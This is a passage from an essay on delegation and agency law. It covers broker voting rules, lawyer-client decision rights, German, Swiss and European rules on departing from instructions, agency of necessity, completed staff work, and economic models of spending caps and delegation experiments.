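Congress later wrote the ban into the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, and extended it to votes on executive pay. NYSE Regulation's *Application of Rule 452 to Certain Types of Corporate Governance Proxy Proposals* (2012) extended the exchange's ban to certain changes to a company's voting rules, including majority voting for directors and an end to staggered boards, on which only some seats come up for election each year. The exchange had previously let brokers vote on these changes without client instructions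 if management supported them.

Companies have since looked for ways to get permission in advance. In September 2025 ExxonMobil announced a program that lets small shareholders give a standing instruction to vote as its board recommends. According to Jones Day's *ExxonMobil Announces First-of-its-Kind Retail Voting Program* (2025), the instruction can cover every vote, or every vote except contested director elections and mergers, acquisitions or divestitures that need shareholders' approval. These exceptions look much like a short version of the exchange's own list, but each shareholder decides whether to apply them.

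The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (proposed 16 September 2026) would let a company use its own discretion more often when voting the proxies that shareholders send it, on shareholder proposals it had left out of its voting papers. A shareholder could opt out for her own shares, but she would have to act to keep the decision, whereas under Rule 452 she keeps it by doing nothing.

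### Lawyers

Rule 1.2(a) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, a template for the states' own rules, divides decisions between lawyer and client. The client sets the objectives of the representation. The lawyer must consult the client about the means, and may take the steps that the job implicitly authorises. The client also decides whether to settle and, in a criminal case, what plea to enter, whether to give up a jury trial and whether to testify.

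Clients can hand over some of these decisions more easily than others. The association's commentary allows a client to authorise a particular step in advance, so he can tell his lawyer to accept any offer above $80,000. If circumstances change materially, she has to consult him again. But a defendant has to make a guilty plea himself, knowingly and voluntarily, and his lawyer can't plead guilty for him under a general permission to do whatever seems best.

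In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the Supreme Court had to place another decision in this scheme, whether to admit guilt at trial. Robert McCoy faced the death penalty on charges of killing his estranged wife's mother, stepfather and son. He insisted that he had been out of the state and that corrupt police officers were responsible. His lawyer, Larry English, thought the evidence was overwhelming and decided that the best hope of avoiding execution was to admit the killings and ask the jury for mercy. McCoy objected strongly before and during the trial, but English told the jury that McCoy had killed the three victims. The jury sentenced McCoy to death.

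The Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Justice Ginsburg wrote that a lawyer manages the trial, including which arguments to make and when to object to evidence, but that the defendant decides whether the defence will assert his innocence. She pointed out that a defendant might care more about not confessing to the murder of his family than about avoiding a death sentence. The Court did not ask whether the confession had affected the verdict. Justice Alito, dissenting, stressed that English had still contested first-degree murder by arguing that McCoy lacked the necessary intent.

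English may well have been the better judge of what a Louisiana jury would believe, but the decision went against him because he had no special expertise in which outcome McCoy should mind most. *McCoy* lets a client veto such a plan, but it does not require the lawyer to get specific permission. In *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), a lawyer had explained a similar plan to a client who neither agreed nor objected, and the Court held that the lawyer could go ahead.

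### What the reserved acts have in common

Decisions that general permission does not cover tend to share certain features. Many are hard to undo. A settlement ends the claim, and a grandson who has spent his gift may not be able to return it. Gifts also bring the principal nothing in exchange. A merger or a mortgage can be large compared with everything else the agent does. The choice of how to plead or who inherits depends more on what the principal cares about than on anyone's skill. An agent enlarges her own power when she passes her authority to a friend, or when she starts choosing her client's investments as well as placing his orders.

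None of these features is present every time. A change of beneficiary is easy to reverse while the principal is alive and well, and a suitable investment is usually easy to sell. An agent who sees several of these features has good reason to look for specific permission, but the absence of one or two is little evidence that general permission is enough.

Comment h, which applies to agents generally, partly addresses this issue. It identifies three kinds of act that should make a reasonable agent doubt that her principal meant to authorise them. The first is crimes and torts (civil wrongs such as trespass). The second is acts that offer the principal no prospect of economic advantage, such as making gifts or letting others use his property for free. The third is lawful acts with serious legal consequences that are separate from the deal he asked for. For example, an agent told to buy a van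 should hesitate before pledging her principal's warehouse as security for the price.

Comment h therefore supports the concern about gifts and large side effects. It does not single out personal decisions or acts that enlarge the agent's power, so an agent has to look for those in the rules of her profession. It also leaves more to judgment than section 201(a) does, because the agent has to work out what someone in her principal's position would expect, rather than just check for initials on a line as the widow's daughter does.

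### The house and the birthday money

Under her general power, the Uniform Act lets the daughter sell the widow's house but not give a $50 present. This fits the pattern badly. Selling the family home is about the largest transaction most people ever make, and it is very hard to reverse and thoroughly personal. By each of these measures, the sale should need a specific grant more than the present does.

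One answer is that the sale brings in a fair price. The mother exchanges a $400,000 house for $400,000 in the bank, but she gets nothing back for the $50. This suggests that the American drafters cared much more about whether the principal gets something in return than about the amount involved. It also explains the pension waiver and the refused inheritance, which both give up something valuable for nothing.

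But this answer treats the house as a sum of money, and the mother may not have seen it that way. Suppose her will leaves the house to her son and her savings to her daughter. If the daughter sells the house and adds the money to the savings, the son's gift may fail because his mother no longer owns the house. That is close to changing a beneficiary, which the daughter would have needed an express grant to do. Some states have laws that protect the son. Under section 114, the daughter must also normally try to preserve an estate plan she knows about, if doing so is in her mother's interest. Neither protection helps much if she has already spent the proceeds.

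The Swiss list handles the house better because it includes land as well as gifts. But it would also delay the sale when the nursing home's bill arrives and the mother can no longer give permission. No list can handle both situations correctly, because they involve the same act and differ only in the family's circumstances.

### Do fixed lists block sensible acts?

These rules can block what the principal wants. The widow may have sent the birthday money every year for a decade, and nobody who knew her would doubt that she wanted it to continue. Under ordinary agency law, that history would be good evidence of her wishes, just as past practice was for the mechanics at Rachael's service station, but Section 201(a) prevents the daughter from relying on it. Rule 452 can have a similar effect. If a company needs the approval of a majority of all its shares to give shareholders more power, every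 vote that a broker may not cast counts in practice as a vote against.

The argument for lists is that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible exception from a convenient one. A son who is sure his mother would have wanted him to have her car uses the same reasoning as the daughter with the birthday card, and if the mother has dementia, she can't contradict either of them. A principal who can still answer needs the list less, because she can notice a bad gift and complain. It also restricts her less, because her agent can ask her. The list is most useful once she can no longer answer, but that is also when it blocks good acts for longest.

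The objection is a good reason to allow small exceptions to the list, but a weak reason to abolish it. New York lets an agent with general authority over family maintenance continue the principal's customary gifts, up to a total of $5,000 a year, without a separate grant of authority. FINRA's exemption for time and price similarly leaves the broker free to decide where a mistake can do only limited damage. A $5,000 allowance would have limited any fraud while covering the grandson's birthday gifts for the rest of the widow's life.

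It would not have solved the problem of the house. The widow needed to address that in the space for special instructions on the Uniform Act's form, while she was still well enough to sign it. She could have written that the house was meant for her son and that her daughter should sell it only after the savings had run out.

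## When to ask first, and what to do if nobody answers

The widow had to put her wishes about the house in writing because nobody would be able to ask her by the time the nursing home sent its bill. Most principals can still answer questions, but they may answer too late or not at all. A few legal systems have explicit rules on when an agent must ask, how long she must wait, and what she may do if she hears nothing.

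Suppose a grower sends 2,000 kilograms of cherries to an agent who sells fruit in his name at a city market, and tells her not to accept less than €4 a kilogram. By Friday afternoon a glut has pushed the price down to €3, and it is still falling. One buyer offers €2.80 a kilogram for the whole load, €5,600 in total. The agent expects about half that on Saturday, and by Monday the cherries will have rotted. The grower has no phone signal until Monday. She is fairly sure he would want her to accept the offer, but doing so would break his instruction.

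### Departing from an instruction in Germany and Switzerland

Section 665 of the *German Civil Code* (Federal Ministry of Justice English translation, 2002) lets an agent depart from her instructions if she can assume, in the circumstances, that the principal would approve if he knew the facts. She must first tell him and wait for his decision, "unless postponement entails danger". The rule was written for unpaid agents, but section 675 extends it to people who manage someone else's affairs for a fee. Section 692 applies the same rule to anyone who stores another person's goods and wants to change the agreed storage method.

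Article 397 of the Swiss Code of Obligations (*Federal Act on the Amendment of the Swiss Civil Code*, 1911) uses similar conditions but combines them differently.

| | German section 665 | Swiss article 397 |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent must be able to assume | That the principal would approve if he knew the facts | "Safely", that he would have given permission if he had known the situation |
| What she must normally do first | Tell him and wait for his decision | Obtain his permission |
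| When she may go ahead without an answer | When waiting is dangerous | When circumstances prevent her from obtaining permission |
| If she departs without meeting the conditions and he loses by it | No special rule in the section | She counts as having done the job only if she accepts liability for the loss |

The agent may sell the cherries under either law because she can't reach the grower, waiting until Monday would destroy the load, and she has good reason to think he would take the money. She should still leave him a message before she sells, since she loses nothing by doing so.

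German and Swiss law could give different answers if he had sent tinned cherries, which wouldn't rot, even with him just as hard to reach and the market falling just as fast. A German agent would have to wait until Monday unless she could argue that a falling price is itself a danger. In Switzerland, his absence would be enough to excuse her from asking, but she could sell only if she could safely assume his permission. She probably couldn't, because an owner of tins may well prefer to store them until the price recovers. If she sold them anyway for €5,600 and he could have got €8,000 a month later, she would be liable for the €2,400 difference.

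The word "safely" is only weak evidence that Swiss law requires more confidence from an agent than German law does, because the Swiss Confederation publishes its English text for information only, without legal force.

In one situation, Swiss law requires the agent to ask first. Under article 407, if someone is instructed to pay a third person whatever that person requests, with no upper limit, and the requests are obviously disproportionate, he must tell the principal and withhold payment until he receives further instructions. Presumably this is because late payment usually does less harm than paying a large sum to the wrong person.

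### When the principal has to answer

*Principles, Definitions and Model Rules of European Private Law* (von Bar, Clive and colleagues, 2009) contains the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a model code that European legal scholars wrote with partial funding from the European Commission. Von Bar and colleagues stress that no political body has approved the code, so it is not binding, but it covers more of the exchange between agent and principal than either national rule.

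Under article IV.D.–4:102 of the draft, an agent must ask the principal for a direction when she learns something that requires him to decide something about the job. Under article 3:102, she must also ask for information if she does not know enough about his interests to do the job properly. Article 2:101 requires the principal to give her the information and direction she needs.

If he gives no direction, article 4:103 lets the agent either use the ordinary remedies for breach of contract, which include refusing to carry on, or go ahead on the basis of the "expectations, preferences and priorities" that the principal might reasonably be expected to have. If she goes ahead, she is entitled to a proportionate adjustment of her fee and her deadline, so a principal who ignores her may have to pay more. Article 4:104 lets her rely on the same sort of estimate when she has no time to ask or to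 wait for a reply.

The cherry agent has the further difficulty that article 4:101 requires her to follow the direction she already has. Her best defence is article 3:201, which lets her act beyond the mandate if she has reasonable grounds for doing so, has no reasonable opportunity to find out what the grower wants in these circumstances, and neither knows nor should know that he would object. Between the two of them, the sale then has the same consequences as one he had authorised.

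This is a little more generous than the German and Swiss rules. Suppose the grower once turned down a low offer because a regular customer had paid more and might have taken offence. The agent can't tell whether he would feel the same about fruit that is about to rot. She would struggle to assume his approval, which the German and Swiss rules require, but she could still say she had no reason to expect him to object to this sale.

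### Importance and feasibility

American lawyers have a looser test. Rule 1.4 of the Model Rules requires a lawyer to reasonably consult her client about how to pursue his objectives. According to the bar association's commentary, reproduced in the New Hampshire Courts' *Rule 1.4. Client Communications*, whether she must consult him before acting depends on how important the action is and how feasible that is. During a trial she may have to decide immediately and tell him afterwards. Decisions reserved for the client, such as whether to settle, still need his consent, either at the time or in advance.

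Whether a lawyer should consult her client first depends on how important the decision is and how easily she can reach him. She could easily call him about moving a meeting from Tuesday to Wednesday, but it would hardly be worth his time. If she is thinking of hiring an expert for $40,000, she should make a serious effort to reach him, even if he is travelling. According to the commentary, she should ordinarily consult him about tactics likely to cause significant expense or to injure or coerce other people.

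The test is less helpful when a decision is very important and the principal can't be consulted for a long time. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.4 Communication* discusses a client who has disappeared. His lawyers may be able to file a lawsuit if he specifically authorised it before he vanished and left them enough information to prepare it. That doesn't help a client who disappears before deciding whether to sue.

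If the same test applied to the cherry agent, she could sell on Friday and write to the grower that evening. The price matters a lot to him, but she can't feasibly consult him before the fruit rots.

### Agency of necessity

English judges have been more reluctant to let one person commit another without permission. "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs," Lord Justice Bowen wrote in 1886. As Vollans explains in *Global Technology and Modern Commercial Agency of Necessity*, *agency of necessity* is a rare exception that lets someone bind an owner to a contract the owner never authorised. Courts developed it for ships' masters who ran out of money in foreign ports and could not get instructions from home. A master could sell cargo or pledge the ship to pay for the rest of the voyage. Some other countries reached similar results by treating an agent's implied authority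 as wider in an emergency.

A casebook from Thomson Reuters lists four conditions. The owner must have entrusted the agent with property, her action must be commercially necessary, contacting the owner must be impossible or extraordinarily difficult, and she must act in good faith in his interest.

In *Prager v Blatspiel, Stamp and Heacock* (1924), a London firm was holding furs for a buyer when war cut him off. When he asked for them after the war, the firm told him that it had sold them out of necessity. According to LawTeacher's *Agency by Necessity Law*, the court rejected this defence, even though the firm could not reach the buyer, because he was willing to wait and the furs were gaining value. It also found that the firm had not acted in good faith.

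The cherry agent has a much better case because the fruit is about to rot. A falling price alone might not justify selling the tins. In 1872 the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for the British colonies, treated an act as necessary "in a mercantile sense" if a wise and prudent person would judge it best for the owner in the emergency. This might cover selling tins in a collapsing market. But Vollans describes the test for necessity as strict and narrow, and considers it the main obstacle to wider use of the doctrine.

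If the agent's authority to sell the cherries comes from necessity, the buyer's right to them depends on whether she really could not reach the grower. He has no good way to check this, and he can't safely take her word for it, because an agent's own claims about her authority do not bind her principal.

### People who step in unasked

Suppose the agent is in hospital, and the trader at the next stall discovers that the cold store holding the grower's cherries has broken down. The grower has never met the trader or given him instructions. Section 681 of the German Civil Code still requires the trader to tell the grower as soon as appropriate that he has stepped in, and to wait for the grower's decision unless waiting is dangerous. Section 665 requires much the same of an appointed agent.

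Under section 677 the volunteer must serve the grower's interests, taking account of the grower's actual or presumed wishes. If he should have realised that the grower would not want him to interfere, he is liable under section 678 for the resulting damage, even if he handles the fruit carefully. But if he is trying to avert imminent danger to the grower, he is responsible under section 680 only for intentional harm and gross negligence. He can claim his expenses under section 683 if stepping in suits both the grower's interests and the grower's wishes. In England a volunteer generally has no right to repayment for unrequested help.

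### The owner is ten minutes away

If the grower is at home instead, the agent can get him on the phone within ten minutes. The cherries will not rot in that time, and the price will probably fall by only a few cents.

She has to call him under all of these rules. A ten-minute wait is hardly dangerous, so German law requires her to call and wait, and nothing prevents her from getting the permission that Swiss law requires. She has a reasonable opportunity to find out his wishes, so the European draft's exception for acting beyond the mandate doesn't apply. A lawyer would have to consult a client about a decision this important. Agency of necessity is unavailable when the owner is easy to reach, and the trader at the next stall should call him too.

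In *Springer v Great Western Railway* (1921), bad weather and then a strike delayed a railway's shipment of tomatoes from the Channel Islands to London. The railway's staff sold the tomatoes on the way because they were going bad. The Court of Appeal held the railway liable because it could have asked the owner first.

The call can help even when the only alternative to selling seems to be letting the fruit rot, because the grower may know of one that the agent doesn't, such as a jam factory that would collect the cherries that evening for €3.50. He may also tell her to hold out for €4. In that case the draft requires her to warn him that he is likely to lose the whole load. If he doesn't change his mind, she has to keep the cherries, and he bears the loss.

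The buyer might give her only five minutes to accept. Losing his offer would be dangerous if he were the only buyer left, but not if three others were bidding close to €2.80. An agent should also be a little suspicious of a buyer who can't wait for one phone call, because he may be trying to stop her from making it.

### What silence means

The agent rings the grower, but he does not pick up. She sends him a message describing the offer, and her phone shows he has read it. An hour later he still hasn't replied. Whether she can take his silence as a yes depends on what he failed to answer.

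| What the principal leaves unanswered | Effect of his silence | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| An offer from an outsider | Silence alone does not accept it | Draft, II.–4:204 |
| The agent's request for a direction | She may act on his likely wishes or use remedies such as stopping work | Draft, IV.D.–4:103 |
| The agent's warning that his direction may harm him | The direction stands | Draft, IV.D.–4:101 |
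| The agent's request to buy from him herself, after she has disclosed her plan | He consents, unless he is a consumer | Draft, IV.D.–5:101 |
| An outsider's request that he approve a contract the agent made without authority | The outsider may walk away | Swiss article 38 |

If the grower doesn't reply, the agent may stop waiting and rely on her best estimate of what he wants. This permission is narrower than approval of the sale, which his silence doesn't give her. If she had proposed giving the cherries to her cousin, his failure to reply would be no reason to think he agreed. German law doesn't let her stop waiting just because he is silent if waiting is still safe, because section 665 requires her to wait for his decision rather than for a period to pass. With fresh cherries, she could soon say that further waiting was dangerous.

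Von Bar and colleagues' draft is hardest to accept when the agent herself wants to be the buyer. She then has a reason to hope that her principal overlooks her message, so his silence is weaker evidence of consent than almost anywhere else. For consumers, the draft requires either express consent or a contract specified so precisely that nothing can go wrong. But a small fruit grower running his own business may be no better than a consumer at keeping up with his messages.

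A principal can also mislead outsiders by staying vague. In *Worboys v Carter and another*, reported in Estates Gazette, a land agent agreed to transfer a farm tenancy on behalf of a tenant who never really wanted to give it up. The tenant did not make this clear and gave the other farmer the impression that the deal would go ahead, and the other farmer sold his own farm. The tenant lost before a deputy High Court judge and had to appeal, and he could have avoided much of this trouble by refusing at the start.

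Sometimes a principal is silent because he can no longer decide. An agent in Switzerland who expects her principal to lose the capacity for judgement permanently must notify the adult protection authority where he lives, if this seems appropriate to protect his interests (article 397a). She then has somebody else to turn to and doesn't have to keep guessing alone.

### Does a phone turn every decision into a question?

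Most of these rules excuse an agent from asking only when she can't get an answer in time. A ship's master in 1840 might have waited months for a letter from the owner, but an agent today can send a message in seconds, and the consultant's assistant can probably reach him even on a plane. It may therefore seem that an agent must now ask first whenever these rules would once have let her act without asking.

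This is largely true of departures from instructions. Vollans is probably right that a strict test of necessity limits agency of necessity more than better communication does, but the cherries would pass that test, and the agent's defence would still fail if a working phone was available. The agent also has less excuse than the ship's master for not trying to reach the principal.

But the objection goes too far if it covers decisions the principal has already left to her. If the grower had said "get the best price you can", she could have accepted €2.80 without asking him, even if he was easy to reach by phone. Even the draft requires her to ask only about information that calls for a decision from him. The lawyers' test also takes importance into account, so she need not ask a question just because it is easy to send.

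DeMott points out that constant questions defeat the purpose of delegating. If an assistant sends her employer 40 questions a day and each takes him two minutes, he spends an hour and twenty minutes answering them and may start approving things without reading them. Each question may seem harmless to her because it takes only a few seconds to type. Sending him a finished draft may take less of his attention, though it has drawbacks too.

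DeMott also observes that some principals do not want to be asked. If the grower has told his agent to stop ringing him about every low offer, she can reasonably infer that he trusts her with ordinary price changes, but not that he would accept any price. Where she needs his specific authorization, his irritation does not provide it. She should also consider why he doesn't want to know. He may be busy, or he may want to be able to blame her later.

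This is easier to settle before the first emergency. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 1.4 Communication* advises lawyers to agree with clients at the start on how and how often they will be in touch, and lets a lawyer rule out text messages. The commentary to Rule 1.4 allows lawyer and client to arrange limited or occasional reporting on routine matters. The grower could similarly tell his agent to ring him about any offer below €4, and to use her own judgment if he hasn't called back within an hour.

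The consultant's assistant has no such arrangement, so whether she should ask first depends largely on the hotel's price. Three years of practice probably give her authority to confirm the booking at last year's price, and she doesn't need to interrupt him on the plane, even though it has wifi. If the hotel has raised its price by a third, she can no longer rely on that practice and should try to reach him. If he is asleep and hasn't replied by a quarter to midnight, she has to judge whether he would pay the extra rather than lose the rooms.

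## Drafting, recommending, and acting with notice

The consultant's assistant has two options between asking him and deciding alone. She can leave him a *draft* of the acceptance, which is finished but takes effect only when he approves it. Or she can confirm the booking and immediately send him a *notice*, a message telling him what she has done while he can still object. Both options save him some of the work of deciding.

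### Five degrees of initiative

*Who's Got the Monkey?* (Oncken and Wass, 1974) addresses managers who never have enough time while their subordinates run out of work. In one example, a subordinate stops her manager in the corridor and tells him they have a problem. He knows enough to get involved but not enough to decide on the spot, so he promises to think about it. The "monkey" is the next move, which was hers before they met and is now his. If four subordinates each hand him three monkeys a day, he has 60 by Friday afternoon, and the subordinates are waiting outside his office, complaining that he can't make up his mind.

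Oncken and Wass recommend that a manager and subordinate agree, for each problem, on how much the subordinate will do without the manager. They distinguish five degrees of initiative.

| Degree | What the subordinate does | Controls the timing? | Controls the content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waits for orders | No | No |
| 2 | Asks what to do | Yes | No |
| 3 | Recommends something, then carries out the result | Yes | Yes |
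| 4 | Acts, and tells the boss at once | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Acts, and reports in the routine way | Yes | Yes |

Drafting is a form of degree 3, and acting with notice is degree 4. At degree 5, the boss learns what the subordinate has done from an *account*, a report given periodically or on request.

They tell managers to outlaw the first two degrees. A subordinate who waits for orders contributes nothing until somebody notices she is waiting. One who asks "what should I do?" chooses when to interrupt her boss but leaves him all the thinking, and she can't continue until he has done it. She also gets no practice in finding answers.

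Caroline Wiernicki, a fisheries scientist on a fellowship in a US Navy policy office, describes making this mistake. She had spent hours preparing a summary of an ocean science funding initiative for a weekly conference call. On the call, she went through the background and the possible actions, then asked her supervisor, "What do you recommend we do?" After a long silence, he made a suggestion. Ten minutes after the call, her branch head told her to bring the supervisor options next time, because he had many other things on his mind.

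Banning degree 2 doesn't conflict with the legal duties to ask. The cherry agent who rings the grower, describes the €2.80 offer and advises him to take it has still asked him first, but at degree 3. The ban makes less sense when only the principal has the missing information. If the assistant needs to know whether the workshop is still in October, her employer can tell her in five seconds, whereas preparing a recommendation for each possible answer would waste an hour.

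Harvard Business Review reissued the article in 1999 as *Management Time*, with a commentary by the management writer Stephen Covey that called the advice rather dictatorial. Covey pointed out that a manager can hand a problem back only to someone who wants to solve it and can, and that teaching a subordinate to solve it usually takes the manager longer at first than solving it himself. Subordinates who are afraid of failing in front of the boss will also keep coming back for help, even if he has forbidden it.

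### Completed staff work

Oncken and Wass wanted subordinates to learn "completed staff work", an idea they took from the army. Lerch (1942), in *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work*, set it out for staff officers under the US Army's Provost Marshal General, who was in charge of the military police. (*Completed Staff Work*, a post on a navy captain's blog, notes that some people credit a Canadian brigadier who issued the memorandum in 1943, but an American service journal had printed Lerch's version the year before.)

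Under Lerch's doctrine, the officer studies a problem and brings the chief a solution so complete that the chief need only approve or disapprove it. This is usually a single document, ready to sign, with no covering explanation. The officer may consult colleagues about the details but not the chief, even when a problem is hard, which is when Lerch observed that inexperienced officers most want to ask the chief what to do. Before handing the paper over, the officer should consider whether, if he were the chief, he would sign it and stake his professional reputation on it.

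Lerch accepted that this might mean more work for the officer, but thought the chief's freedom was worth it. The chief shares responsibility for the officer's mistakes once he signs, and receiving a finished letter changes which ones he is likely to catch. If the officer asks an open question instead, the chief has to think the problem through and may notice something the officer has missed. In a finished letter, he can easily catch a wrong date or a phrase that would offend an old friend. He is much less likely to catch a mistake in the choice itself, because the letter doesn't include the better option that the officer rejected.

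Acting with notice takes still less of the chief's time, since he has to respond only if he objects. But by then any mistake has already affected people outside the office, and somebody has to call the hotel, for example, and apologise. Under routine reporting, a mistake may go uncorrected for weeks.

In *Crisis and Confrontation*, a memoir excerpt published in Time, Henry Kissinger warned that very formal procedures could leave a president able only to approve or reject one course. Kissinger, who was Richard Nixon's national security adviser, thought this had happened under Eisenhower. A president who rejects the single recommendation then has no alternative to choose. The Harvard Crimson reported that Nixon dreaded such recommendations because they might be compromises between agencies that had hidden their disagreements from him. His staff therefore collected each agency's recommendation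 and gave him options.

Wiernicki's branch head also asked for options rather than one finished answer. Options take the reader more time, so they are worth preparing mainly when the choice depends on what he cares about. For ordinary correspondence, the assistant can add a line to her draft, such as "The hotel by the station also has rooms, for $2,000 more." This gives her employer a chance to catch the kind of mistake he couldn't see from the finished letter alone, though Lerch would have left the line out.

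### A worked illustration

The following figures are invented to show how the four courses compare. An assistant has to answer a message and is 90 percent sure of the right reply. A wrong reply costs her employer $500. Asking him takes $20 worth of his time, and his answer is always right. Reading a draft takes $5 worth of his time, and he catches 80 percent of her errors. Reading a notice takes $1 worth of his time, and either of them can then undo 90 percent of her errors at $30 each.

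| Course | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 10% × $500 | $50.00 |
| Ask | $20 | $20.00 |
| Draft | $5 + 10% × 20% × $500 | $15.00 |
| Act with notice | $1 + 10% × (90% × $30 + 10% × $500) | $8.70 |

Acting with notice costs the least because she is usually right and most of her mistakes are cheap to fix. If nobody can undo the reply, for instance because it reveals a confidential price to a competitor, her employer learns of the damage from the notice but can't reverse it. The expected cost of acting with notice then rises to $51, a dollar more than acting without telling him, and drafting becomes the best option at $15.

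Drafting depends on the employer's attention. If he catches only 20 percent of errors, a draft costs $5 + 10% × 80% × $500, or $45, and the assistant should ask him instead when the reply can't be undone. Drafting and asking break even at a catch rate of 70 percent. An employer who has approved forty good drafts in a row could easily fall below that without noticing, because each draft looks much like the last. A question at least requires him to think of an answer.

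The assistant may also be less reliable than she believes. If she is right only 70 percent of the time, acting with notice costs $24.10 and drafting costs $35 even with the careful reader, so asking is cheapest again. With the original figures, acting with notice costs less than asking as long as her chance of error is below about 25 percent. When nobody can undo the reply, drafting costs less than asking only if her chance of error is below 15 percent. If that chance is below 1.25 percent, she may as well send the reply herself, because having her employer read it costs more than the errors he would catch.

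The calculation leaves out delay. If a hotel offer expires at midnight, a draft that the consultant reads at six the next morning is no use. If the hotel allows free cancellation until noon, and his assistant reasonably believes that he would want the rooms, confirming with notice is clearly better than letting the offer lapse. Notice protects him much less if the booking requires a non-refundable deposit of $5,000. Notice also doesn't give someone authority they would otherwise lack. If the widow's daughter makes a gift without the express grant she needs, telling her mother immediately does not make it authorised.

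### How high to set a spending limit

An employer can avoid some of these case-by-case choices by setting a limit in advance, such as letting his assistant book any hotel under a certain price. Since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström began this line of work, economists have studied which choices a principal should leave open to someone who is better informed but wants something slightly different. Amador and Bagwell (2013) credit Holmström with pointing out that principals commonly allow a single unbroken range of choices, which economists call *interval delegation*. A spending limit is an example because it allows any amount up to the limit.

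*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) analyses a model in which the principal commits to a set of permitted decisions and the agent picks the one she likes best. He can't make her pay depend on her choice, so he can influence it only by choosing what to permit.

In a simple case, the right choice, θ, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The assistant knows θ and her employer does not, but left to herself she would always choose θ + b, which is too high by b. His loss is the square of the distance between her choice and θ, so one large mistake is worse for him than several small ones adding up to the same distance. He lets her choose any number up to a cap, c.

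If θ is no more than c − b, the cap doesn't affect her. She chooses θ + b, and he loses b². If θ is higher, she chooses c, and he loses (c − θ)². Averaging over all the values of θ gives his expected loss:

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers the cases in which she is free, and the second those in which the cap stops her. To find the best cap, he differentiates with respect to c:

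L′(c) = b² − (1 − c)²

This is zero when 1 − c = b, or c = 1 − b. His loss falls as the cap rises to that point and grows beyond it, so c = 1 − b is the best cap. Substituting it into the first equation gives a loss of b² − 4b³/3.

This result holds because the assistant reaches a cap of 1 − b whenever θ is above 1 − 2b. In those cases θ lies between 1 − 2b and 1 and averages 1 − b, so the cap is the amount her employer would choose himself if he knew only that this was one of the expensive cases.

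| Rule, with b = 0.1 | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The employer always chooses one half | 0.0833 |
| The assistant chooses freely | 0.0100 |
| The assistant chooses freely up to 0.9 | 0.0087 |

On a scale from $0 to $10,000, this assistant always wants to spend $1,000 too much, so her employer should set the limit at $9,000. When the right amount is $8,500, she wants to spend $9,500 but can spend only $9,000, which is $500 too much instead of $1,000. When the right amount is $9,500, the limit makes her spend $500 too little.

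Most of the benefit comes from letting her choose at all, which cuts the loss from 0.0833 to 0.0100. The cap removes only another 13 percent of what is left, though it matters more for an assistant with more expensive tastes. Without a cap, the employer should fix the amount himself rather than give her complete freedom once b is above about 0.29. With a cap, he should leave her some choice until b reaches one half, when she would hit the cap every time and he might as well choose the amount himself.

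The derivation finds the best cap, but another kind of rule might do better, such as a list of approved amounts with gaps between them. Alonso and Matouschek test for this using what they call the backward bias. At each θ, this is the probability that the right choice is θ or lower, multiplied by the gap between what the agent wants at θ and the average right choice in those cases. Here that gives θ × (θ + b − θ/2), or θ²/2 + bθ, which is strictly convex because its curve bends upwards throughout. As *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates their result, strict convexity means that the best permitted set is empty, a single decision or an interval. A list with gaps therefore can't beat the cap in this case.

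Permitting only specific amounts can work better than setting a limit when the right amounts fall into clusters. Jia (2026) gives an example in *Random Cap*, converted here to hotel prices. The right amount is equally likely to be $4,000 or $9,000, and the assistant again wants to spend $1,000 too much. If her employer permits only those two amounts, she picks the right one each time, because the $5,000 she would like to spend on the cheaper event is much closer to $4,000 than to $9,000. A limit of $9,000 would let her spend the $5,000. A company whose events come in two standard sizes should therefore approve two budgets instead of setting one limit.

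Alonso and Matouschek (2007) found in *Relational delegation* that a simple threshold is best for any smooth distribution of right choices if the bias is small. Jia's example is consistent with this, because how small the bias must be depends on the distribution. Jia also shows that an employer who knows only the average right amount can best protect himself against the worst case by drawing the cap at random and telling the agent what it is. Few assistants would accept a randomly chosen expense limit, and Jia acknowledges that such lotteries are uncommon in law.

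This assumes the employer keeps to his rule. If he asks for a recommendation instead and keeps the right to change it, he may learn to take $1,000 off whatever his assistant proposes. She can then add another $1,000 to her next proposal, and he will soon learn little from her figures. A limit gives her no such reason to exaggerate, because below the limit she gets what she chooses.

### Why principals hold on to decisions

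Both calculations suggest that a principal should often let someone else decide. Covey noticed that many managers were eager to take on their subordinates' problems, and even very successful executives told him they found it hard to give up control. Experiments in Zurich suggest that this reluctance costs people money.

Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, had pairs of participants, mostly students, choose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Another was the principal's favourite, another was the agent's, and the other 33 paid nothing. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose or give it irrevocably to the agent. Each player then paid for a level of effort from 0 to 100, which set their percentage chance of learning what all the cards were. The player without the right to choose could recommend a card, and the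 other player made the final choice. They played ten rounds with randomly chosen partners.

Each player earned 40 points from their own favourite card, and Fehr and colleagues varied how much each earned from the other's favourite. When the agent's favourite paid the principal 35 points, a principal who cared only about money should always have delegated, because having the agent do most of the searching was worth more than the 5 points the principal would lose by getting the agent's favourite instead of their own.

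| Principal's points from agent's favourite | Agent's points from principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average profit after keeping control | Principal's average profit after delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

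In the last two versions, principals who delegated earned about 30 and 45 percent more than those who kept control. Because principals chose whether to delegate, the two groups may have differed in other ways too. But Fehr and colleagues asked principals how much effort they expected from the agent. Judging by those expectations, and assuming principals would have chosen the best level of effort after delegating, 68 percent of the decisions to keep control in the third version and 92 percent in the fourth were mistakes. Practice helped only partly. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5 percent of the time in the second half.

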